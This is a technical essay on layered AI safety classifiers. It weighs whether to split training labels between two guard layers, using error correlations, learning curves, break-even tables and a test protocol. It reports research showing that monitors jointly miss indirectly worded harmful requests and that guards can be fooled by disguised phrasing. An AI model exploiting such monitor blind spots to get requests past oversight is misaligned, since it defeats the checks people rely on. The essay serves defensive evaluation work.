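Published test sets are often much smaller. Tuzhykov had about 117 harmless English items for each kind of harm. For three kinds, the service flagged none of them, but the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate extends to 3.2%. Recall for a single kind of harm also changed by up to 3.4 points when Tuzhykov sent the same English texts to the same system again. Wu and colleagues warn that with 1,000 test accounts, a few borderline cases can change the recall they measure at 95% precision.

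Recall is harder to measure than precision on live traffic. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out that a team can easily estimate precision by labeling a random sample of flagged items, but estimating recall requires a search through the unflagged items, where perhaps one in 1,000 is a missed violation. In the first worked example, halving the training data raises that share from 0.10% to 0.13%, and a team would have to label about 315,000 unflagged items per classifier to detect the change reliably.

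The labels would also have to be extremely accurate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026), which uses a language model as the labeler, reports that the labeler's false positives dominate the error when violations are rare. If a labeler wrongly marks 0.1% of harmless items as harmful, about half of the apparent misses in this example will be labeling mistakes.

A team comparing two classifiers can avoid most of this work by running both on the same traffic and labeling only the items they disagree on. Items that both flag or both pass can't affect the difference between the classifiers. At a 1% base rate, a sample of 200,000 items contains about 2,000 harmful ones. With the error rates in the first example and 6% disagreement on harmful items, the team would label at most about 4,500 items.

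## When the two halves come from different sources

Almost all the learning curves measured on safety classifiers come from random subsets of the training data. A random half has much the same mixture of topics, attack styles and labelers as the whole set. A team that wants its layers to fail on different items has a reason to divide the data by source instead. It might train one layer on public datasets and the other on attacks from its own red team (people who try to break a system to find its weaknesses), or train each layer on data labeled by a different team. Each layer then has fewer examples, and none of anything that appears only in the other half.

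### Fewer examples and missing kinds

A team can measure these two costs separately by training three classifiers: one on all the data, one on a single source, and one on a random sample the same size as that source. If R is each classifier's recall on the same mixed test set, then

R(all) − R(source) = [R(all) − R(random)] + [R(random) − R(source)]

The first bracket is the cost of having fewer examples, which a learning curve predicts. The second is the cost of missing coverage.

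The curve can't predict the second cost because every point on it comes from the same mixture of data. Suppose a share s of the traffic belongs to kinds that a layer's source lacks. The layer's error is then

E = (1 − s)·E_own(m) + s·E_missing

where m is the number of training examples from the source, E_own is the error on the kinds it covers, and E_missing is the error on the rest. More data from the same source lowers E_own but may hardly change E_missing, so the last term acts like an extra error floor. For Hutter's memorizing learner, E_missing is 100% however large m is. A pretrained classifier will do better, but only a test on a missing source can measure how much better.

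A by-source split does have one advantage over a random one, because each layer keeps every example of the kinds of threat that appear only in its source. If a kind of threat appears 200 times, all in one source, one layer gets all 200 examples and the other gets none. A random split would give each layer about 100.

Sreedhar and colleagues present their guard trained on 500 examples as a test of whether training data has to be diverse. But they drew the 500 at random, so the sample probably still covered the common kinds of harm in the full dataset. The guard's good score is therefore better evidence about how many examples a guard needs than about how varied they must be.

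### Classifiers tested on sources they never saw

Toraman and colleagues' hate speech study gives the cleanest measurement of missing coverage because it holds the number of examples fixed. They collected 20,000 tweets in English and 20,000 in Turkish on each of five topics (religion, gender, race, politics and sports). They trained classifiers on 18,000 tweets about one topic and tested them on the other four. On average, these classifiers reached 96% of the F1 of a classifier trained on the tested topic in English, and 92% in Turkish. This lowered F1 by about 3 points in English and 6 in Turkish, whereas halving the data lowered it by roughly 0.7 and 1.0 points.

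The results behind these averages vary widely. In English, classifiers trained on other topics did worst on gender, where they reached 91%. In Turkish they did worst on politics, at 90%, followed by gender at 91%. Classifiers trained on sports scored 11% lower on other topics than on sports in English, and 15% lower in Turkish, possibly because they had learned sports slang. But the English classifier trained on gender did slightly better on religion than the one trained on religion.

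These differences between sources are mild, since all the tweets came from one platform and one pool of 20 annotators labeled them under one set of guidelines. Toraman and colleagues also tested two classifiers that other researchers had trained on other data. HateXplain, which uses the same three labels, scored 0.769 on the English tweets, compared with 0.816 for BERT trained on them. HateBERT, which only separates hate from everything else, scored 0.485 on a two-label version of the test, where BERT scored 0.862 and labeling every tweet normal would have scored about 0.52.

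Toraman and colleagues suggest that HateBERT did badly because it was pretrained on Reddit messages. The definition of hate may also have lowered its score, because their two-label test counted tweets that were only offensive as hateful. The same model scored 0.865 after fine-tuning on their tweets. If two labeling teams define harm differently, splitting the data by source trains each layer on a different policy, and a system that blocks whatever either layer flags will enforce both policies.

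Guards for language models can lose much more. Wang and colleagues trained ForeSight, their detector of harmful chatbot replies, on one safety benchmark at a time and tested it on the other four. The table gives F1 for two chatbots, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

| Trained on | Llama, same benchmark | Llama, other four | Qwen, same benchmark | Qwen, other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmEval | 78.5 | 59.3 | 83.1 | 61.7 |
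| S-Eval | 73.7 | 58.6 | 72.0 | 72.2 |
| CatQA | 63.7 | 49.4 | 74.5 | 58.7 |
| ToxicChat | 79.3 | 52.7 | 81.5 | 64.5 |
| WildJailbreak | 70.5 | 41.9 | 72.5 | 59.6 |
| Average | 73.1 | 52.3 | 76.7 | 63.3 |

The average loss is 21 points for Llama and 13 for Qwen. The Llama figures are more reliable because only nine of Qwen's replies to HarmEval and nine to CatQA were labeled harmful, so each of those test sets contained about one harmful reply.

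Not all of this loss comes from missing coverage, because the benchmarks also differ in their share of harmful replies, from 30% to 63% for Llama. Each benchmark also supplied only about 330 to 630 training examples for Llama, similar to a quarter of the pooled data, on which ForeSight scored 63.4. The paper doesn't say which chatbot that pooled test used. Detectors trained on a single benchmark averaged 56.5 for Llama and 66.0 for Qwen across all five benchmarks, including their own. Compared with a mixed sample of similar size, missing coverage lowered F1 by about 7 points if the pooled test used Llama, and not at all if it used Qwen.

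A larger experiment gives stronger evidence that coverage matters apart from size. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, to detect malicious prompts, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. When training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the probes for one model had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin held out one dataset at a time and tested on it, AUC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

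Holding out one dataset removes about 6% of the examples on average. With a learning-curve exponent of 0.5, that loss would raise the reducible error by about 3%, but here 1 − AUC grew 22-fold.

The probes had apparently learned to recognize the datasets. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so anything that identified the dataset also revealed the label. A separate classifier could tell from the activations which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Yet a gap of 12.5 points remained on five datasets that mixed both labels. Fomin tried several standard remedies, including reweighting the examples and balancing the classes, but none closed the gap.

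Adding data from a missing source mainly improves performance on that source. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a small guard tested on PolicyGuardBench, a benchmark built around written safety policies. The guard's score rose from 64.8 to 70.3 after its developers added examples based on the benchmark's training policies, but its scores on two other benchmarks barely changed.

### When a layer lacks some kinds of harmless text

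Training data has to cover harmless texts that look alarming, as well as the types of harm, so that the classifier learns not to flag those texts. Splitting the data by source can leave one layer without such harmless examples.

Sharma and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's classifiers for chemical weapons information. Their written rules listed harmless topics as well as harmful ones, and language models generated training examples from both lists. Including the examples from the harmless list improved robustness by over 40%, even though the classifiers trained without them still had a fixed pool of ordinary harmless text.

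Harmless examples help a classifier catch attacks because they allow the team to set a lower threshold. If the classifier gives high scores to harmless questions about household chemicals, the team has to raise the threshold to keep false alarms down, and more attacks then score below it.

The harmless list had three groups of topics: ordinary chemistry, ordinary subjects outside chemistry, and harmful subjects outside chemistry, such as fraud, which the classifiers were supposed to ignore. The researchers removed one group at a time and retrained. Every removal made performance worse, especially for the classifier that checks replies, and no single group mattered most for both classifiers. Removing a group also reduces the number of examples, and the paper doesn't report a control that removed the same number at random. The drop in performance is therefore an upper limit on the effect of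 missing coverage, though a shortage of harmless text is unlikely to explain the drop, given the ordinary harmless pool.

An experiment in Karne (2026), *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, separates variety from size much better. Karne wrote each of 450 harmful requests in three ways, from indirect to blunt, without changing what it asked for. One version of the guard model Qwen3Guard trained on the original wordings, repeated to match the number of rows in the other version's training set, which contained all three wordings. The table shows results at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. The recall column covers new, indirectly worded harmful requests that a chatbot had been willing to answer.

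| Added training data | Recall | Indirectly worded harmless prompts flagged | Recall on 24 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 44% |
| Harmful requests, original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 46% |
| The same, plus harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones | 4% | 0.0% | 33% |
| Harmful requests, three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless requests, three wordings each | 89% | 1.1% | 55% |

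With the same underlying requests and the same number of examples, two extra wordings raised recall from 42% to 98%. In the third row, Karne added 1,350 examples, and the guard then caught almost none of these requests. The added prompts were indirectly worded, touched on harmful subjects and were labeled safe, so the guard learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of safety. The guard in the fourth row learned the reverse, because its training data contained indirect wording only in harmful requests.

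A by-source split could easily produce both faults. Suppose a team's indirectly worded harmful requests all come from its red team, while its harmless but suspicious-looking prompts all come from users who complained about wrong refusals. If the layers behaved like Karne's guards, the one trained on the red team's data would flag 16% of indirectly worded harmless prompts, and the one trained on the users' data would miss 96% of indirectly worded harmful ones. The pair would raise all of the first layer's false alarms, and the second layer would provide almost no backup. A single guard trained on indirect wording under both labels would do far better.

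### Whether disguised requests need more data

If recognizing disguised requests takes more examples than recognizing plain ones, even a random split costs more than ordinary accuracy suggests.

The idea that robustness needs extra data goes back to image classification. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved it for a simple artificial task. Each item is a list of d numbers. The two classes have opposite averages, θ and −θ, whose entries are about 1 in size, and noise of size σ, proportional to d^(1/4), blurs every number. The argument runs roughly as follows:

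1. A learner that averages n examples, after flipping the signs of those from the second class, estimates each entry of θ with an error of about σ/√n.
2. On an ordinary item, the classifier adds up evidence from all d numbers, and the errors mostly cancel. A single training example is enough for 99% accuracy.
3. An attacker who may change each number by up to ε can push every one in the direction that hurts most, so the errors add up. The classifier withstands this only if εσ/√n is small compared with 1.
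4. The learner therefore needs n to be at least in the order of ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d.

With 10,000 numbers per item, √d is 100. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that, apart from a logarithmic factor, no learning method can do much better on this task.

The result depends on the task, however. In their second example, every number is either 1 or −1, and a classifier that first rounds each number to the nearer of the two undoes the attack completely, so one training example is again enough. For text, the nearest equivalent may be translating or decoding a message before classifying it. In experiments on a set of more than 600,000 pictures of house numbers, accuracy on ordinary pictures levelled off well before accuracy on attacked ones.

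Zhai, Cai and colleagues later showed in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) that much of the extra data needs no labels, because a model can learn from unlabeled items to keep its answer stable under small changes. Chen, Min and colleagues proved in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) that more data can widen the gap in ordinary accuracy between robust and standard models. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) found that more data can even make a robust model less accurate on ordinary items. All of this work concerns small numerical changes, which are a poor model of rewording a request.

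For guards, recent evidence favors variety over quantity. Besides training on subsets of different sizes, Sharma and colleagues varied the number of ways they transformed their examples, such as translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak techniques. In this test, which used a quarter of the full training tokens, adding transformations generally raised the share of attacks caught at a fixed false-positive rate. The paper plots the gains without listing values, so readers can't tell whether doubling the variety helps more than doubling the data.

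Developers already devote much of their training data to disguised examples. *AprielGuard* (2025) lists about 131,000 unsafe training examples for the guard of that name, and 55% of them are adversarial, compared with 11% of the safe ones. The developers chose that share, and it doesn't prove that a guard needs so many adversarial examples. Rewording examples doesn't always help. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), paraphrasing the training data had little effect on a small guard's results on ToxicChat.

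No study seems to plot recall on plain and disguised requests against training size for the same guard and threshold. It is reasonable to expect a guard trained on a random half of the data to lose more recall on disguised requests than on plain ones, because any one disguise is rarer than harmful requests in general. A split by source that puts a whole attack collection in one layer's training data leaves the other layer with no examples of those disguises.

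### What different coverage buys

The split is partly meant to give the layers different gaps, so that each can catch material the other misses. Under the either-flag rule, one layer's low score on the other's material is therefore a poor reason to reject the split.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a classifier has 90% recall when trained on all the data and 88% when trained on a random half. Suppose also that the data comes from two sources, each covering half of the harmful traffic. A layer trained on one source catches 90% of the kinds it has seen and 60% of the others, for an average of 75%. If the two layers' misses are otherwise unrelated, both miss 4% of harmful items (10% of 40%), so the pair catches 96%. Two layers trained on random halves together catch 98.6% if their misses are unrelated, but only 88% if they miss exactly the same items. In this example, splitting by source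 is better only if the random halves' misses overlap enough to bring their combined recall below 96%.

Splitting the data by source also leaves less protection if one layer fails or an attacker learns to evade it. In this example, recall falls to 75%, compared with 88% for the random split.

Using different sources doesn't guarantee different mistakes, as Karne's tests of existing monitors show. Karne compared four text guards from different developers and three monitors that read the chatbot's activations. Of the 21 pairs, 15 missed harmful requests together more often than independent errors would predict. On 344 requests that the chatbot refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were softened, the best single monitor let through 153 and the best pair let through 108. But the pair also raised more false alarms, and at the pair's false-positive rate the best single monitor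 let through 116. Despite their different designs, all the monitors shared a weakness, a tendency to treat blunt wording as a sign of harm.

This test was hard because Karne chose requests whose wording had already misled the chatbot, but it still shows that two sources can have the same gap. Splitting by source helps when the sources contain different kinds of attack, and helps much less when both consist mostly of plainly worded requests.

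The table compares random, stratified (category by category) and by-source splits.

| | Random split | Stratified split | By-source split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples per layer | Half | Half | Depends on the size of each source |
| Examples of a common kind | About half in each layer | Half in each layer | Often unequal |
| Examples of a kind found in one source | About half in each layer, but uneven if rare | Half in each layer, if the kind has a label | All in one layer, none in the other |
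| One labeling team's bias | In both layers | In both layers | In one layer |
| Overlap between the layers' misses | Probably large when data is plentiful | Probably similar or slightly larger | Probably smallest |
| Cost that a learning curve predicts | Nearly all of it | Nearly all of it | Only the part due to size |

A stratified split helps with rare categories but doesn't make the layers more different. Sharma and colleagues warn that low-quality attack examples can make a classifier worse. If one source contains such examples, a by-source split limits the damage to one layer.

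One compromise is to divide the harmful examples by source and give both layers the full range of harmless ones. Each layer then learns which suspicious-looking texts are harmless, while still learning about harm from a different collection. However, both layers will train on any harmful text mislabeled as harmless, and a layer may still classify a style of wording as safe if it appears only in the other layer's harmful source. The team can reduce the second problem by rewording some harmful examples from each source in the styles of the shared harmless set, as Karne did with indirect requests.

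## A worked estimate for two layers with half the labels each

A disjoint split raises each layer's miss rate, but it may also make the two layers miss different items. The system's overall miss rate falls only if the second effect is larger than the first.

Suppose that each layer misses a share m of harmful items. If their misses are unrelated, both layers miss m² of the items. If they miss exactly the same items, both miss m. The error correlation ρ says how far the pair is from the first case toward the second:

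joint misses = m² + ρ·m(1 − m)

Alotaibi and Ahmed give the general version for layers with different miss rates, m₁ and m₂:

joint misses = m₁m₂ + ρ·√(m₁(1 − m₁)·m₂(1 − m₂))

Both formulas assume that the two layers check the same items. They don't describe an attacker who keeps rewriting a request until it gets past both.

### The break-even correlation

If a layer trained on all the data misses 10% of harmful items, and the errors of two such layers have a correlation of 0.7, then both miss 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.09, or 7.3%, of harmful items. The second layer misses 73% of the items the first misses.

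Now the team trains each layer on a separate half. If the exponent b is 0.3 and the error floor is zero, the halving factor is 1.23 and each layer's miss rate rises to 12.3%. If the correlation stayed at 0.7, the pair would miss 9.1%. To bring joint misses back to 7.3%, the correlation has to fall to

ρ = (0.073 − 0.123²) / (0.123 × 0.877) ≈ 0.54

The table repeats the calculation for other exponents and floors. The last column compares the two layers, each trained on half the labels, with a single layer trained on all of them, which misses 10%.

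| Exponent b | Miss rate after halving, no floor | Break-even ρ, no floor | Break-even ρ, floor of 3.3% | Break-even ρ, floor of 6% | Break-even ρ against one layer, no floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.7% | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 12.3% | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 14.1% | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

The split pair misses less harmful content than a single classifier, even when its layers make quite similar mistakes. But a team that can run two layers can also train both on all of its labels. A pair trained that way is the more relevant comparison, and it is harder for the split pair to beat.

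Splitting the labels increases errors less if the learning curve has a floor, meaning an error rate that more data cannot reduce, and some floor is realistic. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which describes a guard for chatbot replies, reports a review of 3,107 errors that an intermediate version made on benchmarks and internal tests. The reviewers counted 66.6% as genuine mistakes by the model. The rest came from wrong benchmark labels or disagreements about policy, which more training data would not remove. If the same share applied to the 10% miss rate in the example, the floor would be at least 3.3%.

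However, a floor of this kind also limits how far the correlation can fall. If a test item is harmless but labeled harmful, two good layers will both pass it, which counts as a joint miss. With a 6% floor consisting of such items and b = 0.3, the measured correlation would be about 0.52 even if the layers' other misses were unrelated. The correlation could therefore fall by at most 0.18 from its starting value of 0.7. Breaking even requires a drop of 0.07, to 0.63, which is about 40% of the maximum possible drop.

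### False alarms add up

Under the either-flag rule, if each layer has a false-positive rate F and their false alarms have a correlation ρ_F, the pair's false-positive rate is

2F − F² − ρ_F·F(1 − F)

A lower correlation reduces joint misses but increases false positives. Assume that each full-data layer has a false-positive rate of 1%, that halving the data multiplies this rate by 1.23 as well, and that false positives are as correlated as misses.

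| | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged | Precision at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, all the data | 10.0% | 1.00% | 47.6% |
| Two layers, all the data, both correlations 0.7 | 7.3% | 1.30% | 41.9% |
| Two layers, half the data each, both correlations 0.54 | 7.3% | 1.80% | 34.3% |

The split pair in the last row breaks even on misses but raises 38% more false alarms than the pair above it. To keep the false-alarm rate at 1.30%, the correlation between false alarms would have to rise to 0.95 while the correlation between misses fell to 0.54. With an exponent of 0.5, no correlation would be high enough, because a single layer trained on half the labels would already flag 1.41% of harmless items.

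In practice the team would raise both thresholds until the pair's false-positive rate was back at 1.30%, and each layer would then miss more harmful content. We can estimate the effect roughly with the two-curve model, in which harmful and harmless scores each follow a normal curve. If the two correlations are equal, the break-even falls from 0.54 to about 0.35. Against a single layer with a 1% false-positive rate, it falls from 0.79 to about 0.47. Leaving out false alarms therefore makes the split look much better than it is.

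Calculated false-alarm rates can be badly wrong, too. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured seven safeguards one at a time and predicted from those rates that the full stack would refuse 60% of a set of harmless prompts, but it refused 83%. Their stack included safeguards that change how the chatbot answers, so the combined rate of two plain classifiers should be easier to predict, but a team should still measure it.

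### How far a split might lower the correlation

No published study seems to have trained safety classifiers on disjoint subsets of one dataset and measured how often they miss the same items. Sreedhar and colleagues came close. They trained guards on four random subsets of WildGuardMix at each size, and two random subsets of 5,000 would share only about 290 examples. But they reported each guard's F1, not the errors the guards shared, so evidence on the correlation has to come from other experiments.

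The starting value of 0.7 has some support. Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, fine-tuned the same pretrained model 40 times on the same 4,601 examples of toxic and harmless text, changing only the random seed. The seed sets the order of the examples and the starting values of the small layer that produces the label. After dropping the five weakest classifiers, the researchers counted how often two of the rest gave a text different labels. For two yes-or-no classifiers with the same error rate e, that disagreement rate D determines the error correlation:

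ρ = 1 − D / (2e(1 − e))

The classifiers had an average error of 15.0%, and two of them disagreed on 6.8% of the test texts, which gives a correlation of about 0.73 between their errors. This figure covers misses and false alarms together, and the correlation for misses alone could differ.

The correlation was probably higher on unfamiliar text. The same classifiers disagreed on 8.4% to 8.7% of texts from three other datasets. If they were as accurate on those texts as the public model they were copying, their error correlation was between 0.81 and 0.83. The errors of two layers would then overlap most on content that neither was trained on.

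The best evidence on disjoint halves comes from image networks. *Distributional Generalization* (2020) reports that two classifiers trained on separate data agree with each other about as often as each is right. For yes-or-no classifiers, this would mean that each shares about half of its errors with the other. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that disagreement was typically 1.0 to 1.1 times the error rate for pairs trained on disjoint halves, and about 0.8 to 1.0 times for pairs trained on the same data.

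For a yes-or-no classifier with 10% error, those ratios would correspond to correlations of about 0.38 to 0.44 on disjoint halves and 0.44 to 0.57 on the same data. The image tasks had 10 or 100 classes, so two networks could disagree while both were wrong, and the true error correlations were higher than these figures. The difference between the two conditions is more useful than the figures themselves. Separate data seems to lower the correlation by roughly 0.1, but the example with b = 0.3 requires a drop of 0.16 even before the team corrects for false alarms.

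Separate training data may have even less effect on fine-tuned language models, because they start from the same pretrained parameters and fine-tuning changes them only slightly. In Gomez and colleagues' experiment, disagreement was only 0.45 times the error rate, far below the ratios for image networks. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested three ways of making fine-tuned models differ: new starting values for the added output layer, a new order of examples, and a new random 10% of the training data. Two such samples share only about a tenth of their examples, so the split is nearly disjoint. On text unlike the training data, models that differed only in their samples still agreed too much, and only new starting values reliably made models differ more.

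This weakens the case for splitting the data, since new starting values require no extra labels. The 0.73 already includes their effect. If a team's two full-data layers start from identical output layers, the team should give them different starting values before it considers dividing its data.

The record of similar methods for combining neural networks is also discouraging. Tumer and Ghosh (1996), in *Error Correlation and Error Reduction in Ensemble Classifiers*, found both benefits and pitfalls in making classifiers less correlated, particularly when training data was limited. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) trained each network on a random sample drawn with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of the distinct examples. The combined networks did worse in every experiment because each one had lost too much data. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in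 Deep Ensembles* (2023) found that pushing large networks to differ harmed each one more than the added variety helped. These results are a warning, but they don't settle the question, because these ensembles combine their members' predictions into one answer, whereas a safety system that blocks on either flag gains more recall when only one classifier flags harmful content.

Using different kinds of layer can lower the correlation much further. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks on the actions of AI agents, using 560 actions that a system should block. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of the actions, and both missed the same 5.2%. Independent errors would have overlapped on only 1.1%, so the correlation between the judges' errors was about 0.43. A set of 174 fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4%, but the rules and one of these judges both missed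 only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

A rule layer needs no share of the labeled data, so it avoids the loss from splitting it. It can also be much weaker on unfamiliar content. On a set of actions that the rules didn't target, they missed 52.9%. Even separate language models can misinterpret content in the same way. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), all four classifiers made the same 26 errors, nearly ten times as many as expected if their errors were independent.

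### Three dataset sizes

The next estimate applies the formula to 400 expert labels, 5,000 examples and 50,000 examples. The miss rates are assumptions, chosen to be consistent with the measured curves:

- At 400 labels, halving costs 5 points of recall. Röttger and colleagues' encoders lost 1.6 to 3.3 points of macro F1 at this size, and a set from which experts have removed redundant examples could well lose more.
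- At 5,000 examples, it costs 2 points. NVIDIA's guards lost about 1 point of F1, and Jacob and colleagues' prompt-injection detectors lost between 2 and 3 points of recall per halving between 20,000 examples and 5,000.
- At 50,000 examples, it costs half a point. Gomez and colleagues also trained classifiers on 100,000 toxic and harmless comments, which averaged 94.1% accuracy, while a public model trained on about ten times as many scored 95.3%. That is roughly 0.4 points per halving. (One of their classifiers apparently scored 100% on the test, so the comparison may not be very reliable.)

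Each full-data layer again has a false-positive rate of 1%, which rises in proportion to the miss rate when the data is halved. The correlation between two full-data layers is 0.7 for both misses and false positives. Splitting the labels between the layers lowers both correlations to 0.6, in line with the image experiments, or to a more optimistic 0.5.

| | 400 expert labels | 5,000 examples | 50,000 examples |
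|---|---|---|---|
| One layer's miss rate, all the data (assumed) | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| One layer's miss rate, half the data (assumed) | 30% | 12% | 10.5% |
| Joint misses, both layers on all the data | 19.4% | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| Break-even ρ, ignoring false alarms | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Joint misses after the split, ρ = 0.6 | 21.6% | 7.8% | 6.7% |
| Pair's false-positive rate after the split, ρ = 0.6 (1.30% before) | 1.67% | 1.67% | 1.47% |
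| Joint misses after raising thresholds to return to 1.30%, ρ = 0.6 | 24.5% | 9.2% | 7.3% |
| The same, ρ = 0.5 | 23.1% | 8.4% | 6.6% |

With 400 labels, splitting them clearly hurts. At equal false-positive rates, the pair misses about 5 percentage points more harmful content, or about 4 points more if the correlation falls to 0.5. Two random sets of 200 examples differ more than two large halves do, so the correlation might fall further than it did for the image networks, but it would have to fall very far to make up the difference.

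The middle column is the most uncertain. If halving 5,000 examples lowers recall by only 1 point, the break-even correlation is 0.62 before any adjustment for false alarms, and the split could roughly break even. But Jacob and colleagues' detectors lost recall much faster below 5,000 examples, by around 12 points per halving, perhaps partly because they received fewer training updates. A 5-point loss would lower the break-even correlation to 0.40.

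At 50,000 examples, splitting the data only slightly reduces each layer's accuracy, but it also does little to reduce joint misses. With a correlation of 0.6, joint misses fall from 7.3% to 6.7%, and this improvement disappears once the team raises its thresholds to keep false alarms constant. If the correlation reached 0.5, the pair would miss 0.7 points less. But large random halves of one dataset are very similar, so a large drop in correlation is least likely at the dataset sizes where splitting reduces accuracy least. If the correlation fell only to 0.68, the split pair would miss 7.5% even before the team raised its thresholds, slightly more than two layers trained on all the data.

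### Testing the split directly

A team that already has its labels can train on half of them now, so it needs none of these assumptions.

The comparison should also include a third pair, with both layers trained on the same half but with different seeds. Comparing this pair with two full-data layers measures the harm from having fewer examples, and comparing it with two layers trained on separate halves measures the benefit of separate data. In the first worked example, having fewer examples raises joint misses from 7.3% to 9.1% if the correlation stays at 0.7, so separate data would have to lower them by at least 1.8 points to make up for the smaller training sets.

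1. **Divide the data.** Set aside one labeled set for choosing thresholds and another for the final test. Keep all versions of a rewritten example in the same set. Then split the remaining data randomly into halves, category by category, and repeat with about five different splits. Viering and Loog note that keeping the categories in proportion reduces the variation between runs.
2. **Train the layers.** For each split, train two layers on each half with different seeds. Train about four layers on all the data, also with different seeds. Start each layer's output values at random.
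3. **Match the training steps.** Give the half-data layers as many updates as the full-data layers, which usually means twice as many passes through the data.
4. **Retune the settings.** Tune the settings separately for each training set, as Viering and Loog recommend. Give both sizes the same number of tuning attempts, and choose the settings on data held back from that layer's own training set.
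5. **Set the thresholds.** Use the threshold set to give every pair the same combined false-positive rate, such as 1%. Setting each layer to 1% separately would let the split pair raise more false alarms and look better than it is.
6. **Count the joint misses.** Run every pair on the same harmful test items and record which ones get past both layers. Report the results for each category as well as overall, and check the pair's actual false-positive rate on the harmless test items.

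The full test comes to 24 training runs. Sreedhar and colleagues' runs each took one to four hours on a machine with eight A100 processors, so at that speed the test would take one to four days, plus tuning time. A team can start with one split and stop there if the result is lopsided.

The size of the test set is more likely to be the obstacle. Suppose the split pair misses 1 percentage point less harmful content than the full-data pair, and the two pairs give different results on 5% of harmful items. The team would then need about 3,900 harmful test items to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Repeating the splits reduces noise from training but not noise from a small test set.

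Results for small categories will be much less certain. If a category has 100 harmful test items and no joint misses, its true joint miss rate could still be about 3%. When there are five or fewer joint misses, Yang gives a limit on the rate rather than an estimate, which is a sensible rule here too. A team may still learn something useful if the same category gets worse in every split.

The team should judge the split by comparing joint misses at the same false-positive rate, and use the correlation only to explain the result. Lower correlation is the purpose of the split, but in the first worked example the correlation can fall from 0.7 to 0.54 without preventing any additional misses. Each layer's own recall is also a poor guide. In Yang's tests, an extra pack of rules reduced the rule layer's misses by 20% but caught nothing that a panel of three judges had let through.

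It should also decide beforehand whether an item that a layer sends to a human reviewer counts as a catch or a miss. Yang found that five conclusions reversed depending on this choice. If nobody is available to review these items, they should count as misses.

Finally, a fixed test set doesn't show what happens when attackers can see which requests get through and adjust the next one. If the split pair does better on the fixed set, the team should have its red team attack both complete systems, with the same time and number of attempts for each, before choosing one.
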